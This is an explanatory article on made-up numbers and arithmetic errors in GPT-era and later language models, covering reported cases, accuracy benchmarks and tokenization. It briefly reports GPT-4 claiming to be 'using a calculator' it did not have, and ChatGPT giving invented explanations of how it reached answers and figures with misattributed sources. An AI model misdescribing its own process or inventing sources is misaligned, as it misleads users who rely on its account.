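# Made-up numbers in early GPT models, and what handing calculation to code did and did not fix

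## Reported cases: wrong sums and invented prices in early GPT models

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous collection of writing to continue text, one small piece at a time. The best-known early series came from the American company OpenAI, which released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI opened the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, using a revised GPT-3 called GPT-3.5, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. The models before GPT-4 could write readable prose on almost any subject, often including numbers such as sums, distances, populations and company earnings. Many of these numbers were wrong, but they were worded as confidently as the correct ones.

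Developers soon tried letting the model pass a calculation to a calculator program or write a few lines of Python code for a computer to run. Such a program adds correctly every time, but it does not contain facts such as the price of a kettle or the number of sheep in Turkey. How much this could fix therefore depends on which numbers were wrong and why.

### From an unfinished sentence to a number

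Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia, is 1,611 metres high according to a 2016 GPS survey, though some websites still give the older figure of 1,622. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog post from around January 2025, compares how several GPT models finish "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". GPT-2 XL finished it with "about 1,000 metres".

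That is some six hundred metres short, too large an error to count as an approximation. But the answer is grammatical, has the right unit, and is a believable height for a mountain. All of this follows from the model's basic training, in which it predicts what comes next in a text, a vast number of times. A sentence that ends "in metres, is" should continue with a number of metres, and for a mountain that number should be in the hundreds or thousands. GPT-2 had learned this pattern, but a model can do fairly well at prediction without learning the height of any particular mountain.

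A model predicts text in pieces called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a long number usually takes several. GPT-3.5 wrote the mountain's height as "1", then a comma, then "611". OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, showed the probabilities for the last token as 75.29% for "611", 23.68% for "622", and 0.13% for "613". Both the new height and the old one came from the training text, and the new one was about three times as likely.

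The model supplies only the probabilities. A separate step picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the process repeats. Usually this step picks at random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, written *T*, changes the weights. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes, and roughly one in four people who asked GPT-3.5 for the height would get 1,622. At *T* = 0.5 the program squares the probabilities, so "611" rises to about 91% and "622" falls to about 9%. At *T* = 0 the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gets the same answer every time, but this doesn't help GPT-2, whose most likely answer may be wrong.

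The user sees only the sampled token, so "1,611" looks the same whether its probability was 99% or 30%.

The effect of temperature is easy to see in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), which lists 157 passages that GPT-3 completed in August 2020, nearly all of them at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7. One passage describes a photograph of four composers and mentions that Erik Satie died in 1925 and Francis Poulenc was born in 1899. At temperature 0, GPT-3 dated the photograph to the 1920s, which Marcus and Davis accepted as close enough. At 0.7 it dated the photograph to 1926, a year after Satie's death. Another passage was about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. At 0.7, GPT-3's continuation turned to the founding of a cremation company "with 145 locations". GPT-3 supplied this number unasked, following the usual pattern of sentences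 about large companies.

### Wolfram's questions to ChatGPT

ChatGPT brought such outputs to a mass audience. Stephen Wolfram's essay *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, published on 9 January 2023, goes through a series of them. Wolfram's company makes Wolfram|Alpha, a website that answers questions by calculating from curated data, and the essay argues for connecting it to ChatGPT. He therefore had a strong incentive to choose questions on which ChatGPT would do badly and Wolfram|Alpha well. The errors are still real, and anyone can check several of them.

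Wolfram's opening example is the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, which is about 6,300 miles. ChatGPT's reply sounded convincing but was wrong, by hundreds of miles according to a reader who commented beneath the essay. According to Wolfram, the model could have repeated the distance if its training text had stated it, but otherwise it could only generalise from the distances between other cities. This is not good enough, because finding the distance requires an algorithm that computes the length of the arc between the two cities from their latitudes and longitudes. The same reader noticed that Wolfram|Alpha's own answers on the page did not quite agree, with 6,313 miles in one place and 6,296 in another, presumably because the calculations used different points within each city or different models of the Earth's shape.

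Wolfram then pasted the correct distance into the conversation and asked again, and ChatGPT gave the right figure. A model can reproduce a number already in the text much more easily than it can supply one itself.

In the next case, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer for 3 to the power 73, which has 35 digits, and surrounded it with a short explanatory essay. Few web pages have probably ever printed the correct number, so the model had little to repeat. The order of writing also makes the task awkward, because a model writes the leading digits first, whereas anyone who multiplies on paper starts with the last digit and carries leftward.

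ChatGPT also got the circumference of an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 12 wrong, in a reply that Wolfram admits he would have been inclined to believe. It made another error with the integral of *x*² cos(2*x*). (The correct result is ½*x*² sin(2*x*) + ½*x* cos(2*x*) − ¼ sin(2*x*), plus a constant.) Asked how it had reached its answer, ChatGPT produced a worked explanation with mistakes much like those of a student who has not understood the method. Wolfram comments that the explanation was also made up and did not describe how the model had reached its answer. A plausible derivation is therefore no evidence that the result is right.

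ChatGPT also named the wrong countries as the largest in Central America. When asked a follow-up question, it gave the underlying figures correctly, so its mistake was in putting them in order. When Wolfram asked about livestock in Turkey, it gave specific animal numbers and named a relevant source, but Wolfram described the numbers as "basically just 'made up'".

### Calculation errors and invented quantities

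All of these outputs, including GPT-2's thousand metres, are numeric confabulations, in which a model outputs a specific number that it has neither computed correctly nor reproduced from a source, with no sign of doubt. The term excludes false numbers copied from a source. For example, if GPT-3.5 had given the height of Mount Bartle Frere as 1,622 metres, it would have been repeating an outdated source.

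The most important distinction within that class for judging the remedy is between a *calculation error*, which is a wrong result from correct inputs, and an *invented quantity*, which is a made-up input or fact. One rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether a careful person who knows the mathematics and has a good calculator, but no reference books, could answer the question. If so, a wrong answer from the model is a calculation error. If that person would have to look something up, the model has probably invented a quantity.

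The wrong answers for 3 to the power 73, the ellipse and the integral are calculation errors under this test, because each question contains everything needed to answer it. The Central American ranking is also a calculation error once the correct areas are given, since sorting numbers is a simple computation. The Turkish livestock figures are invented quantities, because arithmetic alone can't produce a count of sheep.

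The question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo is harder to classify. It contains no numbers, so a person with only a calculator could not answer it, and the distance ChatGPT gave counts as invented. But the distance can be calculated from the two cities' coordinates. Many practical questions are mixed in this way, and a program can answer them only if something else supplies the missing figures correctly.

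Another comment under Wolfram's essay describes an answer in which GPT-3 made a correct comparison using a wrong figure. The commenter had asked the model about Mercury at temperature 0.81. One reply gave the radius of Saturn's moon Titan as 2,576 kilometres and Mercury's as 3,030 kilometres, and concluded that Titan was smaller. A calculator would have confirmed this, because the comparison is correct for those two numbers. But Mercury's radius is about 2,440 kilometres, so Titan is larger. The figure 3,030 is very nearly Mercury's diameter in miles, which the same reply had given correctly a few lines earlier.

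Early language models made mistakes even in ordinary addition. Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, a paper from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, reported that GPT-3 and AI21's own model Jurassic-1 did well on two-digit sums but confidently gave "nonsensical answers on 4-digit additions". They too were presenting a remedy, a system that routes sums to a calculator, but it counts in their favour that they reported the same failure in their own model. They expected that even with more training and larger models, language models would not match the robustness of a 1970s pocket calculator.

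Misunderstanding the task probably wasn't why GPT-3 got sums wrong. OpenAI tested its addition with few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples before the real question, and Karpas and colleagues used those results for comparison. A prompt might state that 2,314 plus 4,508 is 6,822, give several more solved sums, and end on a new sum with the answer missing. The model learns nothing permanent from the examples, which are just more text to continue, but they make a number in the same format by far the most likely continuation. Even with solved sums of the same length in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy fell steeply as the numbers grew longer.

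### Company figures and prices

Company accounts are good test cases for invented figures because the answers can be checked against published filings. In early December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the magazine Fast Company asked it for a news story about Tesla's latest financial quarter. ChatGPT wrote a coherent article with made-up financial figures. The request made this more likely, because a story about quarterly earnings needs figures and the model had no access to the results.

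A more famous case followed in February 2023, when Microsoft demonstrated a new chatbot for its search engine, Bing. A Microsoft executive asked it for the key points of the clothing company Gap's latest earnings report and for a comparison with a competitor, Lululemon. The audience noticed nothing wrong, but Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, later checked the figures against the companies' reports and published the result in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023).

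Bing's summary of Gap's earnings report gave the correct net sales, $4.04 billion. It described the gross margin of 37.4% as adjusted for impairment charges, but that was the unadjusted figure, and the adjusted one was 38.7%. Two other figures appeared nowhere in the report. Bing gave an operating margin of 5.9%, when the report had 4.6% before adjustment and 3.9% after, and earnings per share of $0.42, when the report had $0.77, or $0.71 adjusted. It also said Gap forecast sales growth in the low double digits, when the company expected a decline. For Lululemon, Bing gave a gross margin of 58.7% instead of 55.9% and earnings of $1.65 a share instead of $2.00, but it got the company's cash and inventory right.

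*Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023), published in Fortune, reported the same discrepancies and Microsoft's reply that it expected mistakes during the preview period. Gordon noted that the errors went unnoticed at a public event because the answers were well written.

The Bing case is not strictly about an early model. Fortune (2023) reported in March that Microsoft had confirmed the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. The case is therefore little evidence about GPT-3. It does show that a model can invent a figure even when the right one is in the document it is summarising, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation for invented quantities.

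On 29 May, The Washington Times (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, for the most popular YouTube video of 2010. ChatGPT named "Bed Intruder Song" and credited it with 62 million views that year. The right answer was Justin Bieber's "Baby", with more than 400 million. The economics blog Noahpinion complained more broadly that the economic statistics ChatGPT supplied were "routinely fictitious, with misattributed sources". This is one user's impression rather than a measured rate, but the false attribution matches what Wolfram saw in the livestock answer.

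Prices are harder for a model to get right than any of these. A mountain's recorded height changes only when someone surveys it again, but a share price changes by the second on a trading day, and a shop can change its prices at any time. The model's stored numbers don't change after training ends. Karpas and colleagues give the Apple share price and the exchange rate between the dollar and the Moroccan dirham as examples of data that a fixed model, by design, cannot keep up with. They add that a model has no access to private records such as company databases, where many prices are kept.

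A product may have had no single correct price even on the day training ended, because shops charge different amounts for the same product and one name may cover several versions of it. Something similar happened elsewhere in the Bing demonstration, when the chatbot listed a "short cord length of 16 feet" among the drawbacks of a handheld vacuum cleaner and cited an article about a cordless model. Brereton noted on dkb.blog that another version sold under the same name does have a cord, so the description probably came from the wrong product.

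For the mountain, two values shared almost 99% of the probability because the training text contained few others. For the price of a kettle, the probability would probably be spread across dozens of amounts from different years and shops, with $24.99, $29.99 and $34.99 all fitting the sentence equally well. The model then samples one of them. Lowering the temperature does not help much, since the most likely price is at best the one that appeared most often on old web pages. The output gives the price to the cent, which suggests to a human reader that somebody looked it up.

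### "Hallucination" and "confabulation"

The usual word for false output of this kind is "hallucination", though writers use it loosely. Fortune applied it both to a chatbot that insisted on incorrect information and to one that tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Some critics dislike the word because in medicine it means a false perception, and a language model doesn't perceive anything when it continues a sentence. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the term treats software as a person and makes errors sound like quirks.

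"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders, where it describes a patient filling a gap in memory with a made-up account, without intending to deceive. That is closer to what happened with the Turkish sheep, where the model filled a gap with fluent text. But the word is still a metaphor from human psychology, so Shaw's objection partly applies. Both words were in use by the spring of 2023. In *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up*, a short note recommending an article by the journalist Benj Edwards, the programmer Simon Willison wrote of "the hallucination/confabulation problem" without choosing between the two terms.

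### How much a case can prove

A single reported case is enough to show that a model can get a sum wrong, but the cases are almost no evidence of how often this happens. They also show what the errors look like. The wrong number appears in a grammatical sentence, with the right unit and a believable size, and sometimes with a named source or a worked explanation.

One reason is selection. Marcus and Davis reported that they designed their passages to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled reasonably without recording them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among the rest, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". Most people who posted a screenshot of a wrong answer had selected it at least as heavily, and few explained how.

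Missing settings are another difficulty. Users of GPT-3 complained that articles about its mistakes almost never gave the temperature or the full prompt, and that the model could write "I don't know" if the prompt made that a likely continuation. The complaint is fair for GPT-3, because a bare question does not make an admission of ignorance likely. It applies less to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human judgements of its answers, and which still invented figures when people asked questions in the ordinary way.

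The models' answers also vary at random, and a screenshot records only one of them. Wolfram (2023), in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, written when his company's plugin for ChatGPT came out that March, warned that the same question could bring a different answer on another try, sometimes better and sometimes worse. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* includes a small experiment that sent the prompt about Mount Bartle Frere to the later model GPT-4o 500 times at temperature 1. The model answered 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 metres six times. Anyone who posted one of those six answers would have been reporting a real error, but readers could not have told it from an error that happens every time.

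## Accuracy tests without tools, from GPT-3 to 2026

Reported cases don't show how often models make errors, but the error rate for arithmetic is easy to measure. A program can generate thousands of random sums, send them to a model and check every answer. Researchers have run such tests on GPT models since 2020. The tests measure only calculation errors, not invented quantities such as prices.

### GPT-3's ten tasks

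*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, includes ten arithmetic tasks with 2,000 random problems each. Eight tasks involve adding or subtracting numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. Another involves multiplying two numbers below 100, and the last combines three one-digit numbers, as in 6+(4×8). OpenAI phrased the questions like "What is 48 plus 76?" and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

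The tasks were slightly easier than their names suggest. For "five-digit" addition, the program drew numbers from 0 to 99,999, so in about a fifth of the problems at least one number had fewer than five digits.

OpenAI ran every task with few-shot prompts, with a single solved example (one-shot) and with none (zero-shot). The full-sized GPT-3 scored as follows.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
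|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 86.4% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 78.7% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5% | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
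| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers | 9.8% | 14.3% | 21.3% |

Even in the few-shot column, addition accuracy falls from 100% at two digits to under 10% at five. Occasional slips would not produce such a steep fall, so whatever GPT-3 did with short numbers mostly stopped working on longer ones. If it had added column by column, with the same small chance of a slip in each column, its score of 80.4% at three digits would mean that it got each column right about 93% of the time, and it would still have got about 70% of five-digit sums right.

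The zero-shot column is closer to what people got when they typed a question into GPT-3 without solved examples. Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 34.2% to 80.4% without any change to the model, so a good part of the failure on short sums came from the prompt. The examples made little practical difference on five-digit sums.

Accuracy was much higher on three-digit subtraction than on three-digit addition, even though most people find subtraction harder. One possible reason is answer length. About half of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 have four digits, whereas a difference never has more digits than the larger number. In a later experiment, answers longer than the numbers being added caused most of GPT-3.5's mistakes.

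Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, measured in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In its appendix, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports few-shot accuracy on two-digit addition of 11.9% for the version with 6.7 billion parameters, 55.5% for 13 billion and 100% for the full 175 billion. The 13-billion version scored below 10% on every other arithmetic task except two-digit subtraction. The full model, with about thirteen times as many parameters, was reliable on two-digit sums and fairly good on three-digit sums, but still got most five-digit sums wrong.

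These scores fit at least two explanations and cannot show which is right. A model that mainly remembered sums would do worse as the numbers grew, because the web could contain a large share of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100 with their sums, but not of the ten billion pairs below 100,000. A model that calculated by an unreliable method would also do worse, because longer numbers require more steps. OpenAI favoured calculation, partly because a search of the training text found very few of the three-digit problems, and partly because the wrong answers often lacked a carried 1.

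### ChatGPT and GPT-4

By the spring of 2023, short sums no longer distinguished the best models from one another. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test called MATH 401. It has sixteen groups of 25 problems, ranging from sums below ten to logarithms, trigonometry and long expressions with brackets, plus one problem on Euler's identity. The correct results were calculated in Python to four decimal places, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.001 of the result.

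GPT-4 scored 84% and ChatGPT 74%. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from shortly before ChatGPT, scored 57%. Meta's OPT, which has as many parameters as GPT-3, scored only 22%, so size alone does not explain the improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's further training on human judgements helped. This is plausible, but OpenAI had not published enough about the models to rule out other explanations.

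GPT-4's total may be slightly too high. OpenAI limited how many messages users could send it, so Yuan and colleagues asked it only the groups of questions in which ChatGPT had made mistakes, and evidently gave it full marks for the rest.

The models improved most clearly at addition. One group of 25 problems in MATH 401 covers adding and subtracting whole numbers of up to twelve digits. GPT-4 answered 24 correctly, ChatGPT 20 and InstructGPT 2, as calculated from the published percentages. GPT-3 had answered fewer than one in ten correctly with numbers less than half as long, though on a different set of problems and with different prompts.

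Multiplication improved only for small numbers. ChatGPT correctly answered all 25 test problems with whole numbers below 100, a task on which GPT-3 had scored 29.2%. With numbers up to 100,000, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got every product wrong. For 71,786 × 21,638, ChatGPT gave 1,551,402,068 instead of 1,553,305,468.

ChatGPT's answer is off by only about 0.1%, so a person checking it by rounding would have accepted it. The first three digits and the last two are correct. These are the easiest to get, because a rough estimate gives the first few and the last two depend only on 86 × 38. The errors are in the middle digits, which depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers and involve many carries.

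Some other errors may have come from misreading the problem. ChatGPT gave 10.31554 for 5.5507 to the power 2.0434, but the correct answer is about 33.19. Its answer was much closer to the product of the two numbers, about 11.34, so Yuan and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT sometimes treated the power sign as a multiplication sign. GPT-4 no longer did this.

GPT-4 also did far better on long expressions with brackets, scoring 96% against ChatGPT's 68%. But GPT-4 wrote out the steps every time, whereas ChatGPT sometimes gave only an answer, so the two scores do not measure the same task. For some logarithms, GPT-4 wrote that it was "using a calculator", although the chat window did not have one.

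In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, Loeber describes pasting a list of dollar amounts into ChatGPT and getting a total that looked right but was off by 0.3%. Loeber then sent GPT-4 random strings of 2 to 24 numbers, each from 1 to 100, with twenty strings of each length, and asked it to reply with only a number. GPT-4 multiplied two numbers correctly 95% of the time, three numbers 30% of the time and four numbers 5% of the time, and it never got a longer product right.

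Loeber first guessed that GPT-4 had seen so many sums in its training text that it could repeat them. To test this, Loeber used numbers between 812,300 and 812,400, which probably appear in very few worked sums on the web. GPT-4 still got every sum of two or three such numbers right, which is hard to explain by repetition alone.

When GPT-4 added 24 of these large numbers, its totals were either off by about 0.2% or too low by about 16.67%, which is one sixth. Leaving out four of the 24 nearly equal numbers would produce a shortfall of that size. Loeber concluded only that GPT-4 seemed to handle these prompts in two different ways.

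Loeber also found that accuracy depended heavily on the temperature and the prompt, so any single accuracy figure for a model partly reflects those choices. On a set of still larger sums, GPT-4 got 14 out of 20 right. With the temperature at zero, it got 93.5% of 400 right, and with a more insistent prompt 97.5%. In most of the remaining errors, the thousands digit was one too low, as if GPT-4 had missed a carry from the hundreds. GPT-4 also did much better when asked for the "sum of" several numbers than when the same numbers had plus signs between them.

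### How the models split numbers

To add two long numbers on paper, a person lines up the units, the tens and so on. A language model receives the numbers as tokens, which may not line up by place value.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 used tokens made by a method called byte pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair that occurs side by side most often in a large body of text, and makes that pair a new token. It then repeats this, counting pairs that include the new tokens, until it reaches a set number of tokens. The method works well for words, but its results for numbers depend on chance features of the text, such as how often a particular year or price appears.

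*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found no clear system in GPT-3's number tokens. Nearly all multiples of ten up to 990 had their own token, but many of the numbers between them did not. For example, 710 might be one token while 711 is two. A four-digit number could be a single token, two tokens split after the first, second or third digit, or three tokens. Two numbers of equal length could therefore be split differently, and GPT-3 had to learn from its training text which digits belonged together.

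For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI replaced this with a regular scheme. Every string of one, two or three digits has its own token, and the program cuts longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. Singh and Strouse suspected that this difference would make the models worse at addition, and used 8302080 + 3529456 as an example.

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
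|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

When the digits are grouped in threes from the right, the sum becomes three small additions: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. Each group in the answer depends only on the two groups above it and any 1 carried from the group to its right. This example has no carries between groups.

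Grouping from the left makes the same sum much more awkward. The first groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, and a 1 carried from 208 + 945 makes this 1,183. The second groups leave 153 after the carry, and the last digit is 6, so the full answer is 11831536. Because a token holds at most three digits, the answer is split into 118, 315 and 36, and none of these is the sum of the groups above it.

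OpenAI's programming interface accepts text rather than tokens, so Singh and Strouse could not choose the groups directly and added commas to the numbers instead. No token contains both a comma and a digit, so the commas force the program to group the digits from the right. They tested both versions on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, at temperature zero, with eight solved examples in the same format in each prompt.

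The commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% (68 of 90 sums) to 97.8% (88 sums). The March 2023 version of GPT-4 improved from 84.4% (76 sums) to 98.9% (89 sums).

Accuracy stayed about as high when Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. People rarely write numbers like 8#302#080, so commas probably helped for some reason beyond being common in long numbers on web pages.

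Commas also add tokens, and a model does a certain amount of computing for each token, so the longer prompt might itself improve accuracy. To test this, Singh and Strouse kept the left-hand groups and lengthened the prompt with extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. In another version, they put separators between the left-hand groups. Neither change raised accuracy to the level reached with ordinary commas, and the misplaced separators often lowered it. In some of those cases, GPT-3.5 "corrected" the unusual numbers by adding zeros at the end.

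On a further 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 did about as well without commas as with them when the answer had as many digits as the longer operand. When the answer had an extra digit, as in the example, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Apart from a handful of invalid replies, every wrong answer to these sums had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit begins the second token of the answer. In the example, it is the 3 that had to move over from the first group.

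Singh and Strouse take this regular pattern as a sign that the model followed a flawed method rather than just loosely matching the question to similar sums in its training text. The pattern is good evidence against random guessing, but it doesn't show what the method was. It also comes from GPT-3.5, whose tokens are regular. Grouping digits from the left cannot align GPT-3's uneven tokens consistently, so the experiment only indirectly supports the idea that uneven tokens made GPT-3's sums worse.

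The effect lasted through the later versions of GPT-3.5. It was small in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. Singh and Strouse presume that GPT-4 Turbo is a smaller model than GPT-4. Larger models apparently learn to compensate for the awkward grouping, though not completely.

### Sums of up to a hundred digits

The best models of 2025 could add numbers of ordinary length well enough that finding many errors required much longer ones. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, a study from Google, generated 100 random sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits, with two numbers of equal length in every sum. They sent these 10,000 problems to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and three of Google's own models, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (They also tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could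 run code, which did much better.)

The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer," so the model was not supposed to show its working in the reply. Writing out the working can help a great deal. Loeber found that GPT-4 could add 24 numbers correctly if it added them two at a time and wrote down each subtotal. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, but none did significantly better. They marked leniently, accepting a reply if any number in it was the correct sum.

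Accuracy dropped well below 100% for all six models as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of answers wrong at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues found nearly 18,000 answers with one of two types of error, so at least a quarter of all answers across the models and lengths were wrong.

One of these is a *misalignment error*, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted a misalignment when at least the first six digits of a wrong answer matched such a shifted sum, for any shift of up to ten places. A random answer would meet this condition about 0.002% of the time, so very few of these matches can be accidental. The six-digit rule also excludes misalignments in very short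 sums.

The other is a *close carry error*. In column addition, a column that adds up to 10 or more carries a 1 to the column on its left. Totals of 9 and 10 are the closest cases, because 9 carries nothing and 10 carries a 1. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10 and the answer is 30, so an answer in the twenties suggests a missed carry. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9 and the answer is 29, so an answer in the thirties suggests an unneeded carry. Bie and colleagues looked at the leftmost wrong digit in each answer and counted a close carry error if that digit was off by one in the direction such a mistake would cause.

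Writing the leading digits first makes these cases harder. To get such a digit right, a model that gives only the answer must first work out whether a carry will reach that column, which may depend on columns much further to the right.

Misalignment and close-carry errors together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The share was lowest for Gemma 3 27B, at 55.6%. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits.

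Tokenization also affected GPT-5's accuracy. Like GPT-4, it receives long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, with a shorter group at the end if the length is not a multiple of three. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, so its accuracy rose and fell regularly as the numbers got longer. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned the numbers by exactly three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models appear to use single-digit tokens, but they made more misalignment errors overall, usually by one place.

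Close carries follow a simple statistical pattern. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the others, and makes no other mistakes. It gets one close carry right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 10, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Roughly one column in five is a close carry, so a fifty-digit sum has about ten. A hundred-digit sum has about twenty, which lowers accuracy to about 82%. To get 99% of hundred-digit sums right, a model would have to fail on only about one close carry in 2,000. A calculator avoids these errors because it applies the same exact rule in every column.

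To test the formula, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose *p* for each model to match its overall error rate. This choice guaranteed a match on the overall rate, so the test was whether the formula also predicted where in the answer the first mistake came. If the failures are independent, a model gets exactly *i* close carries right before its first mistake with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. Gemma 3 27B's results fitted this well. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, perhaps because the final digits of a sum depend on fewer columns.

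The gradual decline in this formula is very different from GPT-3's collapse between three and five digits. Claude Opus 4.1 seems to have had a method that mostly worked at any length, while GPT-3 had none that worked on long numbers. But the formula describes only carrying, and leaves out misaligned numbers, which usually ruin the whole answer.

Singh and Strouse, by contrast, had found that GPT-3.5's accuracy did not depend on how many carries a sum contained. The two results are compatible. Singh and Strouse counted every carry, including easy ones such as 9 + 8, and used numbers of at most nine digits. When they added commas to the numbers, GPT-3.5 got only 25 of the 1,300 sums wrong, and 24 of those answers were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. Carrying within a token may be easy for such a model because it can learn the sums of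 three-digit numbers as units.

### Later models and multiplication

Newer models can also multiply fairly long numbers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of products right when multiplying pairs of four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no written working. In 2023, GPT-4 got every product wrong in the hardest multiplication group of MATH 401, where most problems involved five-digit numbers.

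Much smaller models still make many mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five downloadable models, whose names indicate 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, 16,991 multiplications ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. The prompt was just the multiplication and an equals sign, and the reply could have at most ten tokens, which left hardly any room for working.

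The scores ran from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. GPT-3, which has more than two hundred times as many parameters as that Qwen model, scored 29.2% on products of numbers below 100, while nearly half of the problems here included a number of three or more digits. Better training has evidently made up for a much smaller size. Accuracy still fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Gemma-4-E2B, for instance, got 40% of products right for two-digit numbers, 2.6% for three-digit numbers and 0.8% for a three-digit number multiplied by a four-digit one.

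Bolton and colleagues tested whether multiplication fails in the same way as addition. A 2026 study by Wen and colleagues had found that mistakes in ten-digit addition cluster where a column is close to producing a carry, much like the close carries in the Google study. When Bolton and colleagues fitted Wen and colleagues' formula to Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication mistakes, it predicted them less well than a constant error rate. Problems without carries still had the highest accuracy, but the mistakes were not concentrated in the borderline cases. Multiplication requires computing several intermediate products and then adding them, so errors can occur at many steps.

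When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. For example, a 4 might become a 2 or a 6, but rarely a 3 or a 5. This pattern disappeared in the highest places, where most of the wrong digits were off by one. The wrong answers had an average error of just 1.1%.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is even or odd more reliably than it tracks the digit itself, but they had not yet checked this by examining the model's internal workings. The pattern was much weaker in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, even though that model got more of the products right. The pattern was absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

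## Comparing accuracy with the training text

Test scores alone could not show whether GPT-3 had calculated its sums or remembered them, so researchers examined the training text. OpenAI searched it for whole sums, and the results suggested that GPT-3 had calculated its answers. Others counted how often single numbers occur and found that models did much better with common numbers than with rare ones, which looks more like memory, though both findings could be true.

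### OpenAI's search for copied sums

OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in its test, written either with symbols, as in "268 + 457 =", or in words, as in "268 plus 457". It ran a similar search for the 2,000 three-digit subtractions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports matches for 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right with few-shot prompts, so copying these sums could explain at most about one in a hundred of its correct answers.

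GPT-3's wrong answers also suggested that it was calculating, because some of them missed a carry. Missing a carry in 268 + 457 gives 715 instead of 725, and there would be no particular reason for a model that recalled answers from a memorised table to make this mistake. The paper does not report how many of the errors were missed carries.

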